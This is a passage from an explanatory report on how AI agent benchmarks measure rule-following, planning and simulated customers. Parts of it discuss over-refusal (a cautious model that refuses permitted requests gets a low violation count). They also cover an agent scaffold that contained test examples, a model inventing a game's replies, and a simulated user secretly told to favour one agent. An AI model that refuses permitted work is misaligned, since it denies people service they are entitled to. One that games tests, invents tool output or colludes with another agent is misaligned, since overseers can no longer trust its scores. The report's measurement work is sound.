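GPT-5 was also both a candidate and the judge, so it could have been lenient towards its own transcripts. Cao and colleagues checked 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the rejections. The judge therefore seldom rejected a success wrongly, but the check didn't measure how many violations it missed, so it can't rule out leniency.

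Success and compliance often go together. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a leaderboard from a Princeton University group, covers 13 agents on a cleaned set of 26 airline tasks, and its three most accurate agents also have the three highest compliance scores. The link is weaker among the other agents, where one with 59.2% accuracy has a compliance score of 0.92 and one with 73.8% accuracy has a score of 0.88.

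### Violations per opportunity

Kimi may have complied better with the rules partly because it did less. The last column of the retail table shows that it left out almost three times as many expected actions as Mistral. An agent that never issues refunds, for example, also avoids issuing forbidden ones.

To allow for this, divide the violations by the occasions on which the model could have committed one:

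$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{violations}}{\text{opportunities}}$$

Suppose the kettle shop runs three models through 200 conversations each and counts skipped identity checks. A model has an opportunity to skip a check whenever it opens or changes a customer's account.

| Model | Opportunities | Checks skipped | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 9 | 5% |
| B | 150 | 6 | 4% |
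| C | 6 | 3 | 50% |

Model C tells nearly everyone to wait for a colleague, so it had only six opportunities to break a rule. It has the fewest violations but by far the highest rate of violations per opportunity. With so few opportunities, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is wide, from about 12% to 88%, but even 12% is more than double A's rate. A model that did nothing would have no violations, but its rate would be undefined because it would have no opportunities. Crime counts from artificial towns such as Emergence World should also be divided by the number of opportunities to commit a crime.

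Testers have to decide what counts as an opportunity to break a rule, and that depends partly on the software. If the refund tool rejects anything over $100, no model can break the cap, so the test can't show which models would. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, avoids this by including operations that the software will carry out but the policy makes inappropriate. It also helps to start every model at the same decision, with the same customer asking for the same $140, so that a model can't lower its count by avoiding the decision.

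### Refusing what the rules allow

A model can easily achieve a low violation rate by refusing every request. But the shop's policy entitles the kettle owner to $80, so a model that refuses the claim has also got the policy wrong. A rule-following score therefore needs a second rate, the share of permitted requests that the model refuses or fails to complete.

τ-bench mixes the two errors in a proportion that differs between its domains. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks are impossible on purpose, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, who ran τ-bench with real people as the customers, point out that its pass mark merges completing a request with correctly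 declining one.

The mixture alone can reverse a ranking. Take a cautious model that declines every forbidden request and completes 85% of the permitted ones, and an accommodating model that declines 80% and completes 95%. If a share *q* of requests is forbidden, the score is

$$S = q \times \text{(forbidden requests declined)} + (1-q) \times \text{(permitted requests completed)}$$

When 38% of requests are forbidden, as at the airline, the cautious model wins by 91% to 89%. When 6% are, as at the shop, the same model loses by 86% to 94%. This may partly explain why Kimi, which tends to leave actions out, beat Mistral on the airline tasks (48% to 40%) but lost to it on the retail ones. A company can put its own share of forbidden requests into the formula if the benchmark publishes the two rates separately.

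### Faulty tasks and answer keys

The audit by Zhu and colleagues is also the source of the idle agent that passed 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model when τ-bench came out, passed 35%. Zhu and colleagues also found a smaller fault in the text matching. An agent could pass 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks by reciting the whole database, because its answer would then contain the required words.

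Some of the answer keys were wrong. For Ethan Martin's task, the original key required the agent to send a $150 certificate, which the policy forbids, so an agent that followed the rule failed. In *SABER*, an Amazon study, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found enough such errors to cap airline scores at roughly 70% and retail scores at around 92%. They also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones too vague. For example, one customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the key accepts only one.

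They reviewed every task, corrected the answer keys, added missing detail to the instructions, and ran three models on both the original and revised versions. The last column shows results with their own scaffold added, which is described below.

| Airline tasks | Original | Corrected | Corrected, with the added scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 80.3% |
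| Qwen3 Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 78.2% |

GPT-5 went from last to first, possibly because it had been following the policy more closely than the others and losing points for it, though the clearer instructions may also have helped. The scores are noisy. Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made tests, gives a standard error of 7 points for a single pass of GPT-5 through the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Averaging three runs reduces the error somewhat, but the original order of the three models could well have been due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 20-point gap between GPT-5 and Qwen on the corrected tasks.

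Others have repaired τ-bench differently. Princeton HAL dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of known faults, so each of the remaining 26 is worth nearly 4 points. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* records that the group also removed one agent's results in December 2025 because its scaffold contained examples from the test. Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* describes an audit for τ²-bench that dealt with simulated customers who ended conversations too early or lacked some of their constraints. For τ³-bench, Sierra corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks, using fixes from Amazon's audit and from outside contributors, including Anthropic. A score for "τ-bench airline" can refer to any of several different tests, so a buyer shouldn't compare two models unless both took the same one.

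*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine other rule-following benchmarks and found similar faults. In WorkArena++, an office simulation, one task allows at most an hour between consecutive bookings, but the scorer uses 24 hours instead, so it passes schedules that break the rule. In TheAgentCompany, an agent has to tell managers whether their budgets cover some equipment, but replies with the wrong verdict got full marks as long as the totals were right. The tax section of RuleArena rejected correct answers because its reference program ignored an instruction to enter zero when a line came out negative. In one case the correct answer was $703 owed, but the program calculated a $387 refund. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of 300 reference answers and narrowed a gap between models.

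### Changing the reminders, the wording and the pressure

The scaffold in the last column of the airline table restates the relevant rules just before the agent changes anything, asks the customer to confirm the change, and trims the conversation history. Cuadron and colleagues built it because they saw agents make more errors as conversations grew longer and act on outdated information. On the corrected tasks, the scaffold did not change the order of the three models, but it narrowed the gap between first and last from 20 points to 4. On the original tasks, it moved Qwen from second to first and Claude from first to last.

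In a separate test with Qwen, reminders raised the corrected airline score from 58% to 68%, confirmations to about 69%, and both together to about 79%. All three versions also trimmed the history, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of conversation length. The gain depended on which model wrote the reminders. Even so, a company that already repeats its rules before every refund has less reason to pay for a model that follows them without reminders.

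Rewording prompts has a smaller effect. Princeton HAL scores each agent's robustness to rewording, and the scores range from 0.74 to 1.00. The least accurate of the 13 agents has the perfect score, presumably because it fails about as often however the prompt is worded. If the score is the share of accuracy that an agent keeps after rewording, the three leading agents, with accuracies of 83.1%, 80.8% and 78.5%, would end up within about a percentage point of each other.

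Translation is a more drastic rewording and can change the rule. Native speakers who reviewed *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ-bench in Southeast Asian languages, found that the Vietnamese text used the word for a travel agent to translate "agent". They classed that error as minor, but they also had a category for errors that could change a task. The published experiments do not include their corrections, so a model that does worse in Vietnamese may sometimes be following a different instruction.

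None of these experiments changed who stated the rule. This matters on a help desk because a customer can write that a manager has already waived the cap. The shop could test for this by putting the same waiver in the policy for one run and in the customer's message for another. A model that pays out $140 in both runs applies the waiver regardless of whether its source has the authority to grant it.

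The farm-driving simulation comes closest to testing models under pressure, since sparing an animal usually used extra fuel. With the extra bullet points about driving mechanics, Claude Sonnet 5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from about 1 point to 21.

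## Checking what a planning score measures

Planning is choosing and ordering actions towards a goal and revising them when things change. A model may be good at choosing and ordering actions but poor at revising them. A refund needs little planning, because it takes only a few steps and the policy mostly dictates their order. Recalling a faulty batch of kettles needs more. The shop has to find out who bought one, check how many replacements are in stock, order the rest, book couriers and write to the customers, and it can't promise delivery dates before it knows the stock. If the supplier then reports a three-week delay, many of the letters need rewriting.

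### Plan scores and outcome scores

Some benchmarks score the plan itself by checking whether every step is possible and in a workable order. Others score only the outcome, such as whether a simulated business survived, how much profit it made or how many points a player collected.

An outcome score and a plan score can differ for the same run. In a household task from *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), GPT-5.5 had to rinse a bar of soap and a cloth and put them on a worktop, along with a scrubbing brush and a plunger. It attempted four impossible actions, but the simulator let it continue and it met every goal. The run would get full marks on an outcome score but fail on a plan score that stopped at the first impossible action.

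Which score to prefer depends on whether the agent can recover from a mistake. If the recall agent tries to book a courier for a parcel that doesn't exist, the booking system returns an error and the agent can try again, so the buyer should judge it by the outcome. If it sends 400 customers the wrong date, it can't take the letters back, so the buyer should find out how often its plans contain a bad step.

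Outcome scores also partly reflect circumstances rather than planning. A model running a shop may make money because demand happened to rise. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models running a simulated supermarket with a policy that had privileged information. *Business Arena* (2026) assesses both the opportunities a model had and the decisions it made. Counting opportunities helps here for the same reason it helps with rule violations.

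### Locating a failure with the Embodied Agent Interface

A failed plan doesn't show which part of the planning went wrong. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits planning into four stages and tests 18 models on each, using tasks from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The table follows one task, cleaning a stained fridge, through the stages.

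| Stage | What the model writes | For the fridge | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | The conditions that must hold at the end | The fridge is not stained | Adding "the fridge is open", which is only a step on the way |
| Subgoal decomposition | The states to pass through | Tap on, rag soaked, tap off, fridge open, fridge clean | Leaving out the soaked rag |
| Action sequencing | The actions, in order | Pick up the rag, take it to the sink, turn on the tap, soak the rag, turn off the tap, open the fridge, clean it | Soaking the rag before turning on the tap |
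| Transition modelling | What each action requires and changes | Soaking needs a running tap nearby and leaves the rag wet | Forgetting that the tap must be running |

Each stage has its own test, in which existing data or software handles the other stages, so a model that misreads goals can still show that it sequences actions well. For sequencing, the simulator runs the model's actions and checks whether they were all possible and whether the fridge ended up clean. For subgoals, a search program first fills in the actions that lead from one state to the next. For transition modelling, the scorer compares the model's rules with rules written by experts, and a separate planning program tries to find a working plan using the model's rules.

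The score for goal interpretation combines precision, the share of the model's conditions that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct conditions that the model listed:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a model lists "fridge clean", "fridge open" and "rag soaked", it has found the one correct condition but added two wrong ones. Recall is 1, precision is 1/3, and the score is 0.5. Models often made this kind of mistake. On VirtualHome, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 70% of the correct conditions, but only 22% of the conditions it listed were correct.

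Some lost points don't reflect a misunderstanding that a buyer would care about. All the models took "serve a meal" to mean putting the chicken on the table, but the answer key requires it to be on a plate. Most people would also describe serving a meal as putting the chicken on the table, and they would still use a plate.

In action sequencing, missing steps were a bigger problem than misordered ones. GPT-4o's plans on BEHAVIOR lacked a necessary step in 36% of tasks and had steps in the wrong order in 9%. These models are from 2024, so their scores don't show how current ones would perform, but the method of locating a failure is still useful. If the recall agent writes to every customer and then stops, it may have interpreted "sort out the recall" as "tell the customers". A clearer instruction might fix that even if switching to a model with a better sequencing score didn't.

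In the main tests, the model has to write the whole plan before anything has happened, so the scores are little evidence of how well it can revise a plan, for example when a supplier is late.

### Formatting errors that look like planning errors

A model has to write its plan in a form that the simulator can carry out, and a writing error can make a task fail just as a bad plan can. On VirtualHome, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed about 76% of the sequencing tasks and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, completed 65%. But the software couldn't parse 6.6% of o1-preview's plans, and another 11.5% named objects or actions that the simulator didn't have. Claude's figures were 0% and 2%. If each failed plan counts under one kind of error, both models left out a necessary step in about 15% of the remaining plans. On BEHAVIOR, where o1-preview made no parsing or naming errors, it beat Claude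 by 81% to 60%.

An invented object can be a real misunderstanding, so formatting doesn't explain all of the difference. A clearer and more recent case comes from *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on text-adventure games, where the player types short commands and reads what happens. Claude Opus 4.8 often typed a command and then invented the game's reply and its own next moves. It did this in 478 of the 1,100 responses that the team audited, and its average peak score on matched games fell from 38.9% to 5.3%. The team now has the affected models submit each command through a tool. When they gave the same tool to Opus 4.6, its score for the whole suite hardly changed (60.4 without, 61.2 with), so the tool doesn't seem to make the games easier.

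Training can also teach a model a test's output format. In *Generate-then-Rank*, Lei and Liang (2026) first trained a model on the output conventions of the Embodied Agent Interface, then trained it to choose between candidate goals. Some of the gain from such training may disappear in software that uses other conventions.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. *ReCAPA* (2026) presents its score of 77% for sequencing on BEHAVIOR as better than o1-preview's, although Li, Zhao and colleagues had measured o1-preview at 81%. The two teams presumably ran o1-preview differently.

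### What text adventures demand

TALES has 122 tasks. Sixty-eight are fairly simple, such as following a recipe, doing household chores or carrying out a school science experiment. The other 54, from a collection called Jericho, are games written for human players, including the classic *Zork*. The prompt contains little more than instructions to aim for the highest score and to try the help command if stuck.

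How much a good score matters to the kettle shop depends on which of the games' demands the recall shares.

| Demand | In a Jericho game | In the kettle recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Finding out by trial which places exist and which commands work | Small, if the shop has documented its software |
| Memory | Keeping track of objects and rooms over hundreds of moves | Large, because the agent must know who has had a letter or a new kettle |
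| Knowledge of the genre | Knowing what lurks in the dark in *Zork*, or remembering a published solution | None, though knowledge of retail helps |
| Recovery | Getting back on course after a death or a reset | Large, because suppliers run late and customers move house |

Another office task would match the games differently. Finding out why last month's accounts don't balance, for example, takes a great deal of exploration.

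Knowledge of the genre makes the scores particularly hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary for its first move in *Zork* included the words "I know the classic walkthrough". Cui and colleagues think the model differs from earlier ones less in this knowledge than in its ability to return to the remembered solution after something goes wrong. That ability is closer to what the recall requires, although an agent in a real shop has no published solution to return to.

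TALES can't separately score the skill closest to planning. Cui and colleagues wrote software that detects when a model keeps repeating a failed command or tries to use something that isn't there. They couldn't detect badly chosen actions in the same way, because a wasted move looks just like exploration. A low score may also come from poor attention. The suite includes a version of Simon Says in which the model only has to repeat commands it has been given, and scores on it correlate at 0.79 with scores on all of TALES. That correlation is high for a game that requires no planning, although it is raised a little because nine of the 122 tasks are Simon Says games.

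### Changing the steps, the memory or the token budget

A planning score also depends on how many moves the model gets, what it can remember and how many tokens (pieces of text) it may use for thinking. Several recent experiments kept the model fixed and changed one of these limits.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes runs on a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In some runs, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. In others, the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning and compressed long histories. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with odd hidden rules (in one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion) and had models play each game several times. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) added a memory scaffold to ten models working on long tasks.

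| Test | Model | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jericho | GPT-6 Astra | From 100 moves to 500 | 24.9 | 66.9 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, low effort | From its own notes to preserved reasoning | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, own notes | From low to maximum effort | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Games with hidden rules | Claude Opus 5 | From no record of earlier attempts to a full record | 36.6 | 48.2 |
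| Long tasks | Kimi K2.5 | Adding a memory scaffold | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Jericho's 100-move limit lowers even a perfect player's score. Following a published solution would earn 58.2 points in 100 moves and 95.8 in 500. GPT-6 Astra earned 43% of the solution's points at 100 moves and 70% at 500, and its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 5 points to 10. Extra moves help much less when a model has stopped making progress. OpenAI's older o3 scored 13.3% in *Zork* with 100 moves and only 20.9% with 1,000. Among seven models that Cui and colleagues compared, those that repeated failed commands most often in the easier games tended to gain the least from a longer run of Jericho (a rank correlation of −0.82).

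Extra memory sometimes lowers a model's score. None of the ten models in *Beyond pass@1* gained from its memory scaffold, and six did worse. The kind of memory also matters. In the games with hidden rules, Kimi K3 averaged 48.0 with a full record of earlier attempts but 40.4 with only the short lessons it had drawn from them. Li, Qiu and colleagues suggest that a summary can preserve a mistaken conclusion that the model could correct from the full record. Claude Opus 5 scored about 48 or 49 either way, so it led Kimi by 8 points when both kept only lessons and by almost nothing when both kept full records.

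The effect of the token budget depends on the memory. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 varied by 45 points across the effort settings when it had only its own notes, but by only 3 points when the software preserved its reasoning. With notes, the run cost about $26,000 at maximum effort and $38,000 at low effort. A buyer who saw only the scores with notes might pay for a high effort setting that makes little difference in software with better memory.

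The effect of a whole scaffold is just as hard to predict. In a football-management simulation, *FromPitch2Board* (2026), three scaffolds, including the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, beat a simple one without memory by 0.18 to 0.48 standardised units. Switching between the two models changed the score by less than 0.1. But in *CEO-Bench* (2026), a long business simulation, agents did worse under Claude Code and Codex, and took fewer turns per simulated day. A scaffold tuned to one game may also not work in another. The Decoder reports that a hand-made scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% in a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game but left it at 0% in an unfamiliar one.

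Some of these differences could be due to chance. In *AgenticSTS* (2026), a model playing a card game won six of ten games with a library of skills and three of ten without a scaffold. If the library made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 37% of the time.

### Where current models stand

Planning results go out of date within months. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra's best score is 99.9%, though its 62.7% with only its own notes is probably the fairer comparison. With its reasoning preserved and effort set to maximum, it also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

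The simpler TALES games are nearly solved. Claude Fable 5 scored 100% on the recipes and household chores and 93.3% on the science tasks. The Jericho games are still difficult. In 29 of the 54, GPT-6 Astra didn't reach the maximum score in any of five 500-move runs.

Models also seem to be getting better at learning from experience, although the evidence comes from different games. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 attempts at an obscure card-based game. In the games with hidden rules, which Li, Qiu and colleagues published in October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23 points between its early and late attempts. Its best attempts averaged 80.1, compared with 84.3 for the best human player, but its average over all attempts was higher (61.0 to 53.5).

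In one of those games, an agent running a haunted inn learned which rooms were safe for which guests, but it didn't plan ahead and left a later guest with nowhere safe to stay. A recall agent at the kettle shop could make the same mistake by sending the last replacements in stock to customers who were happy to wait.

### Whether game scores predict practical work

Games might still be a convenient way to choose a model for office work if the models that did well at games also did well at office work. But published correlations mostly compare games with other benchmarks. In *AI GameStore* (2026), the ranking of seven models on games correlated at 0.94 with a general index of capability, and their planning scores correlated at 0.82 with their scores on a classic puzzle about stacking blocks.

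These figures are less impressive than they look, because scores on nearly all benchmarks correlate with one another. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studied twelve benchmarks, none of them games, on which 96 model configurations had complete scores. Four imitate paid or multi-step work, including the fictional bank from 𝜏³-Bench. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and these four did not form a separate group. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and Epoch AI warns that comparing models released far apart inflates such correlations.

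What a buyer needs to know is whether a game score adds anything to a general ranking. Write *g* for the game, *w* for the work and *c* for general capability. The correlation left between *g* and *w* after allowing for *c* is

$$r_{gw\cdot c} = \frac{r_{gw} - r_{gc}\,r_{wc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{gc}^2)(1-r_{wc}^2)}}$$

In Zhu's data, one component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores, so a typical benchmark correlates with it at about 0.89 (the square root of 0.794). If a game and an office benchmark were a typical pair, with a correlation of 0.79, the formula would give roughly zero. The game score would then be a slow way to find out which model is better in general.

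Some pairs of tests may not be typical. Zhu found that several components predicted the work-like scores slightly better than one, at least with the simple statistical models that fitted best. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a second component, of borderline significance, groups a factory-building game called Factorio with TheAgentCompany, the simulated office, and two tests of computer use. Success at Factorio may therefore help predict performance at office work in a way that a general ranking doesn't. There is less reason to expect this of a game chosen only because it is difficult.

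Good planning scores don't guarantee good execution either. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) describes an agent-building competition with 149 teams, in which public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 on the planning track (only 20 entries) and −0.13 on the execution track (only 13). The recall agent has to both plan and execute, so the shop could run its own recall twice with each candidate model, once without problems and once with the supplier's delay coming after half the letters have gone out, and count how many customers end up with the right date.

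## Comparing simulated users with real people

Most of the conversational tests described so far use a language model to play the customer, so an agent's score depends partly on how that model behaves. If the simulated customer gives its order number before the agent asks and never gets angry, the agent can score well without skills it would need with real customers. Several teams have measured the difference by giving people the same tasks as the simulated users.

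### The same 165 tasks with people and with simulated users

Zhou and colleagues ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people playing the customers. Each participant read a customer's instructions, chatted with an agent built on GPT-5.2 and filled in a survey about it. Three separate groups each covered every task, which produced 495 conversations. The team then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent, so that the only difference was who played the customer.

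To summarise how closely each model resembled people, they built the User-Sim Index (USI), the average of six scores that each run from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

The first four cover behaviour: communication style, how the user gives information, how the user handles uncertainty and asks questions, and how the user reacts to errors. Each averages several features that software can count. If a feature has the value *M* among simulated users and *H* among people, its score is

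$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, across five levels of task difficulty, between the agent's success rate with simulated users and its success rate with people. Eval measures how closely a model's survey answers match those of the people who had the conversations.

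The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the team compared the three groups with one another. A more capable model wasn't necessarily a more lifelike customer, since Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 and GPT-4o mini scored 72.1. These are some of the differences in behaviour:

| Behaviour | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Style: messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
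| Information: order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Uncertainty: messages that hedge | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
| Reaction to errors: messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns. People were also more likely to accuse the agent when annoyed, while simulated users tended to suggest an alternative politely. The measure of reactions to errors is rough, though, because it counts certain words anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

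These habits make the agent's task easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models as simulated users, reaching up to 77.8%.

Simulated users also gave the agent higher ratings than people did in the survey. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the rating scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check to be successes. Some may not have realised that the agent had changed the wrong thing, but some of the benchmark's answer keys were faulty, so neither people's judgements nor the database check can be assumed to be correct.

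How much the index matters depends on what the simulated user is for. About 7 of the 16.7 points that separate DeepSeek-V3.1 from people come from communication style, and less than 1 comes from the agent's success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 28th of the 31 models, with an index of 60.3, but its calibration error was 0.081, the same as the error between groups of people. A company that only wants to forecast how often an agent will succeed might do better to simulate users with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with DeepSeek-V3.1.

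Instructing a model to act more like a real user may not make it more realistic overall. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, and tested it on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But the share of messages with hedging rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

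### Errors that depend on the task and the customer

Seshadri and colleagues tested the same GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's retail tasks while changing the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone who compared two agents' published scores without checking which model played the customer could mistake a gap like this for a difference between the agents.

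The team then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups, and gave each person four tasks from a set of 18. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants and 50% of the time with simulated customers. The gap is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

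Part of this pattern may be chance. Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs with simulated customers both to sort the tasks by difficulty and as the simulated result. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), making the task look harder than it is. The difficulty labels were also unstable, as 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level when the team asked the simulated customers to be less polite.

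Unstable labels are a less likely explanation for differences between groups of people, who all drew from the same tasks. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Calibration error of simulated customers (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, White, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
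| US, Black, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the American groups was. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the gap was 19 percentage points, though one of those groups had only 22 members. The two groups differed in race as well as dialect, so dialect may not fully explain the gap. A shop with many customers who are older or speak other dialects could still find that its simulated customers represent some of them much better than others.

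Giving the simulated customer a nationality does not reliably reduce calibration error. When Seshadri and colleagues gave it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, the error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

Conversations with real people also failed for different reasons than simulated ones. The team read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the failures with real people, and the user alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of those with real people. A company that read only simulated failures might focus on correcting the agent's actions and overlook that customers often misunderstand what the agent needs from them.

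### People asking chatbots about symptoms

Misunderstandings like these can cancel out the benefit of a model's knowledge. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to work out what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Those who used a chatbot made no better decisions than a control group who relied on search engines or their own judgement.

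The Oxford team compared these results with standard chatbot tests that involve no real users, and the trial also included simulated participants. Models that did well on benchmark tests faltered when people used them. Participants often didn't know what information the chatbot needed, small changes in their wording produced very different answers, and the replies mixed good advice with bad. Some people misunderstood or ignored the advice, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026). A simulated patient that recites the whole scenario and follows every instruction would run into few of these problems.

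The chatbots in the trial are now old. They included Llama 3, according to CADE's *Oxford study warns against relying on AI chatbots for health advice*, and newer models may be better at asking for missing information. The trial also mainly compared using a chatbot with not using one. It is therefore good evidence that tests without people can overstate how useful a model will be, but weaker evidence about whether such tests would lead someone to pick the wrong model.

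### When an error changes the choice

A company choosing between models can tolerate a test that flatters them all equally. Write $r_m$ for model *m*'s success rate with real people and $s_m$ for its success rate with simulated users. The difference between them has a part *b* that is the same for every model and a part $d_m$ that depends on the model:

$$s_m = r_m + b + d_m$$

When the company subtracts one model's score from another's, the shared part disappears:

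$$s_A - s_B = (r_A - r_B) + (d_A - d_B)$$

Suppose model A succeeds with 64% of real customers and model B with 60%. If simulated customers add 14 points to both scores, A leads 78% to 74%, and the company picks the better model even though both scores are too high. But suppose B is bad at asking for missing details. Simulated customers who volunteer everything then help B more than A. If they add 20 points to B's score and 14 to A's, B leads 80% to 78%, and the company picks the worse model.

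Zhou and colleagues found a gap of up to 14 points for GPT-5.2, but people talked only to that agent, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap other agents would share. They reran five of the simulated users with an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the ranking of those users by how closely they resembled people hardly changed. But no people talked to the second agent, so the rerun doesn't show whether people and simulated users would prefer the same agent. Seshadri and colleagues also used a single agent.

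### Studies that compared several models

The most direct evidence comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), in which 107 people held 909 conversations with nine models, either getting help with a maths problem or writing a document, and rated the model out of ten. GPT-4o then played the users, under several prompts, and rated the resulting conversations. The simulated ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.85 to 0.97 in maths tutoring, depending on the prompt, but at only 0.17 to 0.47 in document writing.

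The low figures probably have more to do with how similar most of the models were than with the task. In document writing, people gave seven of the nine models average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, and rated the other two, both small models from the Phi-3 family, well below that. The simulated users also rated those two lower. With the plainest prompt, the rank correlation was 0.27, but the ordinary correlation, which takes account of the size of the gaps between ratings, was 0.86.

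People's ranking of the other seven models may also be unreliable. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same model, they gave it different ratings 78.5% of the time. A second group might have ranked the seven differently, so the study can't show that the simulated ranking of them was wrong.

Making the simulated users more lifelike did not clearly improve the ranking. Dou and colleagues gave GPT-4o detailed profiles of the original participants, including their message length and how often they asked for clarification. The profiles made the messages more realistic and improved agreement with people when the team split the conversations into 27 smaller groups. But for the ranking of the nine maths tutors, a simpler prompt without a profile reached 0.97, while the team's preferred profile reached 0.88. That difference is small with only nine models, but it gives no reason to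 assume that the most realistic simulated users produce the most accurate ranking.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) also found that rankings can be much less reliable among similar agents. It tested 25 agent set-ups from six providers on τ²-bench, using simulated customers and a model judge that read the conversations. Overall, the judge's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the benchmark's own measure of success. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 points, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for wider gaps. No real customers took part, so the study does not compare simulated users with people.

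A simulated user could also favour one model, for example because the same company trained both. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this fault by telling a simulated user to excuse a particular agent's errors, accept imperfect work from it and give it warmer feedback. This shifted the agents' scores and ranks, but four existing sets of checks on simulated users all missed it. The set adapted from the User-Sim Index study missed all ten kinds of fault the team planted.

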